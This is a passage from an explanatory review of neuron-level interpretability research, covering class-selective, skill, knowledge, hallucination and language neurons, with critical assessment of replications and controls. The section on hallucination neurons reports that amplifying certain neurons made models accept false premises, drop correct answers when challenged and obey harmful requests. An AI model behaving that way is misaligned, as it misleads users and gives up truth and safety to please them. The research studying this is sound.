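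In ResNet18, trained on small images from 200 classes, reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2%. In ResNet20, trained on ten classes, cutting average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 changed accuracy by only about 2%. Training for more selectivity lowered accuracy in every model. A shift of selectivity from single units to directions across many units doesn't explain these results, because even the most selective directions found were less selective than before.

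This is strong evidence that a network can classify images without class-selective units. It is weaker evidence about which units matter in an ordinary network, because a network trained under the penalty may compute its answer differently. The index also gives a low score to a unit that carries some information about many classes, so a unit with low selectivity can still be informative.

### Skill neurons

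Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion about single neurons. They studied RoBERTa on seven text classification tasks, including judging the sentiment of a film review. They used prompt tuning, which puts a few trainable vectors in front of the text and leaves the model unchanged. They then recorded each MLP neuron's activation at the positions of these vectors.

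For a task with two labels, a neuron predicts one label when its activation is above its average and the other label when it is below. If Acc is the share of correct predictions, the neuron's predictivity is

Pred = max(Acc, 1 − Acc)

so a neuron that is reliably wrong counts as much as one that is reliably right. The researchers took the best prompt position for each neuron and averaged the result over five rounds of prompt tuning. Using several rounds is a partial check of stability, because a neuron needs to do well with different prompts.

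On one task, the top neurons predicted the label with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the full model after prompt tuning. On another, they did much worse than the model, at 56.0% against 70.0%, so the claim that they are comparable on all seven tasks is overstated. Where activations were measured mattered a great deal. Average or maximum activations on the words of the text, used in earlier work, revealed hardly any highly predictive neurons.

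To test whether the model uses these neurons, Wang, Wen and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to their activations. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell much faster when they disturbed the most predictive neurons first than when they disturbed neurons in random order. The noise was equally strong for every neuron, which makes the comparison fairer than setting activations to zero.

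Similar tasks gave similar neuron rankings. Disturbing the top neurons for two other sentiment tasks harmed sentiment classification of tweets more than disturbing the top neurons for unrelated tasks did. The neurons are therefore somewhat specific to a type of task.

These results are compatible with those on class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos tested whether training has to produce specialised units, while Wang, Wen and colleagues tested whether a trained model relies on the ones it has. A network may rely on specialised neurons that it wouldn't have needed if it had been trained differently.

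A predictivity score can't identify which neurons the network uses without the noise test. In the toy network, h4 has a predictivity of 100% and the other three units are at chance (50%).

### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues argued that a language model stores a fact, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada, in two to five MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. Setting these neurons to zero made the correct answer less likely and had little effect on most other words.

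Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, tested the claim by applying the same method to grammar. The method scores neuron i on a prompt with a form of integrated gradients:

score = v · ∫₀¹ P′(γv) dγ

Here v is the neuron's normal activation, P(u) is the probability of the correct word when the neuron's activation is u, and P′ is the slope of P. The integral equals P(v) − P(0), so the score estimates how much probability the correct word would lose if the neuron's activation were set to zero.

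The method then keeps neurons that score at least 20% of the maximum on at least 70% of the prompts for the same fact. If this doesn't leave two to five neurons, the method raises or lowers the 70% threshold until it does, so the small number of neurons is partly a result of the procedure. At the starting threshold, one kind of fact averaged 0.2 neurons and another averaged 10.5.

Niu and colleagues looked for neurons that make BERT predict a singular determiner ("this" or "that") or a plural one ("these" or "those") before a noun. They used 283 combinations of determiner and noun, each in 1,000 sentences. One neuron in layer 9 appeared in every search for a plural determiner. Another, in layer 10, appeared in 93% of the searches for "this" and 75% of those for "that". Neither appeared in searches for determiners of the other grammatical number.

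Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely and most singular words more likely. The effect extended to words that weren't used to find the neuron, such as "both" and "several", and to "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun but more common with a plural one. The neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

The effect was also small. The change reduced the share of sentences in which the model preferred the correct determiner from 100% to 94.8%, the largest drop among the four sets of sentences reported. In an earlier evaluation on facts, editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

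Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that edits facts by changing MLP weights instead of activations. ROME changed the answer to the edited question in at least 96% of cases, but the change often didn't carry over to equivalent statements. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

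They conclude that the neurons store patterns of word use, not facts. They argue that someone who knows a fact can also recognise it when it is reversed or expressed with a synonym. They add that the method finds grammar neurons as easily as knowledge neurons, in the same layers and similarly concentrated, so finding a few neurons is no special evidence of stored facts.

The evidence against a compact store of facts is good, but some of the tests are very demanding. A model could store the two directions of a fact separately, in which case editing one shouldn't change the other. And if ablating some neurons rarely changes the answer, those neurons may still have held the information, with other neurons holding it too. The more modest claim that a few neurons can make certain words more or less likely still holds.

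Scoring neurons by the probability of the correct word alone can also mislead. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* that a neuron can make correct and wrong answers more likely together. They instead measure the probability of the correct answer relative to the other options in a multiple-choice question. They also shuffle the options and add up the scores, so that a neuron gets less credit when the model guesses correctly by luck.

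### Hallucination neurons

A language model hallucinates when it gives an answer that sounds plausible but is false. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, claim that fewer than one in a thousand neurons can predict when this happens. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured its share of the MLP's output:

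contribution = ‖what the neuron writes‖ / ‖what the whole MLP writes‖

They averaged this over the words that contained the answer, and separately over the other words. They then trained a sparse linear probe to recognise false answers, with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, and called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

The table compares probes on H-Neurons with probes on the same number of random neurons. The last column shows results on questions about things that don't exist.

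| Model | H-Neurons per thousand | Trivia: random / H-Neurons | Biomedical: random / H-Neurons | Invented things: random / H-Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 61.7% / 78.4% | 59.4% / 75.5% | 80.9% / 91.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.01 | 61.1% / 81.0% | 52.8% / 69.5% | 57.4% / 86.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 62.0% / 76.9% | 56.0% / 71.0% | 56.9% / 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 65.2% / 83.6% | 61.8% / 72.0% | 58.2% / 95.9% |
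| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 56.1% / 70.1% | 52.9% / 66.0% | 50.6% / 43.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 68.4% / 82.7% | 66.9% / 74.3% | 69.6% / 96.7% |

The probe in H-Neurons did better in every comparison except the one on invented things in Llama-3.1-8B. This is good evidence from held-out data, which included a subject absent from the probe's training data.

The causal evidence is weaker. Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful requests. They interpret this as "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of truth or safety. But the main results compare different factors for the same neurons, so they don't show whether scaling random neurons would have similar effects. The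 researchers also chose the strength of the penalty partly to preserve accuracy on trivia when the H-Neurons are suppressed, so good trivia accuracy after suppression isn't independent evidence that the neurons are dispensable for other purposes.

### Which hallucination results replicated

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. Detection replicated. Probes on two to nine neurons had an AUROC of 0.955 to 0.974 on biomedical questions, 0.735 to 0.811 on trivia and 0.612 to 0.628 on questions that people had typed into a search engine. (The claim that this exceeds the original results isn't well founded, because it compares AUROC with accuracy.)

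The identity of the neurons didn't replicate as well. When a sparse probe keeps only one of two near copies, a small change in the data can reverse the choice. Cavus and colleagues therefore checked the correlations between neurons, and repeated the selection on resampled data and with a penalty on squared weights, which doesn't force such a choice:

| Questions | Neurons chosen | Strongly correlated with an unchosen neuron | Average overlap between samples | Also chosen with squared weights |
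|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Search engine | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

No neuron was chosen for all three kinds of question, but trivia and biomedical questions shared four, far more than expected by chance. The chosen neurons are therefore examples from larger groups that carry similar information.

Cavus and colleagues also report that the causal effect replicated. They set the chosen neurons to zero or doubled their activations, and compared this with suppressing random neurons from the same layers:

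| Model and questions | Unchanged | Set to zero | Doubled | Random neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

The results give little reason for confidence that the effect is specific to the chosen neurons. The significance test compares suppressing them with leaving the model unchanged, not with suppressing random neurons. On trivia questions, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy by more than half as much as suppressing the chosen ones. On biomedical questions, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by twice as much as suppressing the chosen ones lowered it.

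The drop in accuracy is also surprising, since one might expect removing neurons that cause false answers to raise it. The model may have refused to answer more often, which the scoring counted as wrong. Cavus and colleagues didn't test the model's general abilities, so the drop could also come from general damage to the model.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied four models of similar size answering medical questions. Probes on a single layer predicted false answers with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86 before the model began its answer. Choosing the best neurons mattered mainly for sets smaller than about 50. At around 300 neurons, random sets from the same layer did just as well.

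This helps explain why H-Neurons beat random neurons so clearly in the original paper. In Llama-3.1-8B, 0.02 per thousand is only about nine neurons, and a random set that small is likely to miss the signal even if hundreds of other neurons carry it. The original control shows that some neurons are more informative than average, but not that only those neurons carry the information.

Vankadaru and colleagues then tried to reduce false answers by changing the highest-contributing neurons, the direction of greatest variance or the difference between the class means. They compared these changes with changes to random neurons and unrelated directions on held-out questions. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, none of the three methods reliably controlled false answers, and changing the chosen neurons worked no meaningfully better than changing random ones. The models could still contain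 a way to control false answers that these methods missed.

It is less clear whether one signal covers all kinds of false answer. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reports tests of probes trained on six kinds of task in five models. Their average AUROC was 0.783 on new examples of the same task but only 0.563 on other tasks. Cavus and colleagues found much better transfer between some tasks, such as 0.868 from trivia to biomedical questions. One reason may be that their tasks all asked for facts, while Vaddi and Vaddi also counted errors in moral judgement, financial sentiment and finding bugs in code. Errors of those kinds aren't necessarily hallucinations in the usual sense, so poor transfer between these tasks is weak evidence that hallucinations have several mechanisms.

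### Language neurons and subject neurons

In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) applied one method to specialisation in four academic subject areas, such as biomedicine and the humanities, and to specialisation in English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. They studied three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters each and 939,008 MLP neurons in total.

Let M_d be a neuron's mean absolute activation on text from domain d. Its share for that domain is

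share_d = M_d / (sum of M over all four domains)

A neuron that is equally active in all four domains has a share of 0.25 for each. For each domain, the researchers set the 2% of neurons with the highest shares to zero, after excluding the 0.1% that were most active overall. They then measured the damage to all four domains and subtracted the damage caused by zeroing the same number of random neurons.

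For languages and code, the effects were large. Damage here means the rise in the model's loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct next token.

| Model | Neurons with a share above 0.6 | Damage to the matching domain | Damage to other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.14% | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65% | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84% | 3.37 | 0.006 |

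Removing Mistral's Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 5,300. The loss on English rose by only 0.013.

The random neurons matched the chosen ones only in number, and the researchers drew them only once. The Chinese and Spanish neurons were concentrated in the last layers, so some of the damage could come from their position or high activity. Part of the selectivity is also built in, because setting a neuron to zero can't affect English if the neuron is already inactive on English text. The near absence of overlap between the sets is partly built in too, because a neuron's shares add up to 1, so it can't have a high share for both Chinese and Spanish. Still, an effect of this size is hard to attribute to the choice of random neurons, and it appeared in all three models.

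For academic subjects, no neuron in any model had a share above 0.6, although a linear probe could identify the subject with more than 85% accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues describe the damage as flat across subjects, but their figures suggest some specialisation. Removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 0.12 to 0.18 points on that subject and 0.03 to 0.08 on the others, depending on the model. These are probably fractions of 1, so the drop on the matching subject would be 12 to 18 percentage points.

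The score may also miss specialised neurons. In the toy network, the sign of h4 is the label, but its absolute activation is the same for both labels, so h4 would look completely unspecialised. Han and colleagues, who chose neurons by their effect on the answer instead of their activity, found neurons that mattered more for one kind of reasoning than for others. The result for subjects therefore shows that information can be readable without a separate set of highly active neurons, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of separable function.

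The researchers also tested the language and code sets on 150 school mathematics problems written in English:

| Neurons set to zero | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
| Spanish | 32.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

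With so few problems, differences of a few points mean little, but removing the code neurons clearly hurt mathematics performance in all three models. The name "code neurons" is therefore misleading. These neurons are the most active on code relative to the other three domains, which didn't include mathematics. Someone who tested only the original four domains would have concluded that these neurons serve only code.

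Armstrong and colleagues propose that separate sets of neurons form where the training text divides into different kinds of token, such as Chinese characters and English words. The pattern fits this explanation, but they didn't test it by training models on different mixtures of text. A narrower explanation is that many of the Spanish and Chinese neurons help the model produce words in those languages, which would explain why they are near the output.

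### What the claims that held up have in common

The language neurons and skill neurons did best in these tests, along with the groups of neurons for vowels and addition in Llama 3.1 8B. All of these concern something the model has to get right to produce its next word or label, such as the language of a text or the first letter of a word, so training directly rewards the model for computing it. Next-word prediction doesn't require the model to compute whether its own answer is false, so a signal that correlates with false answers could be a by-product of something else, such as how familiar the question is.

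In each case, the researchers also changed enough neurons together to have a large effect. In the smallest of the three models, 2% of the neurons is about 5,000, so removing them leaves few substitutes. Small sets can also pass causal tests, as the six vowel neurons did, but only because the search had found most of the neurons that could substitute for each other. Sparse probes tend to miss these substitutes, which then remain in the model.

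The successful claims were also comparative. The language neurons mattered far more for one language than for another, and the skill neurons mattered more for similar tasks than for different ones. Both results can hold even if other neurons could do the same job. The hallucination claim included the idea that only the chosen neurons could do the job, and that part failed when Cavus and colleagues resampled the data.
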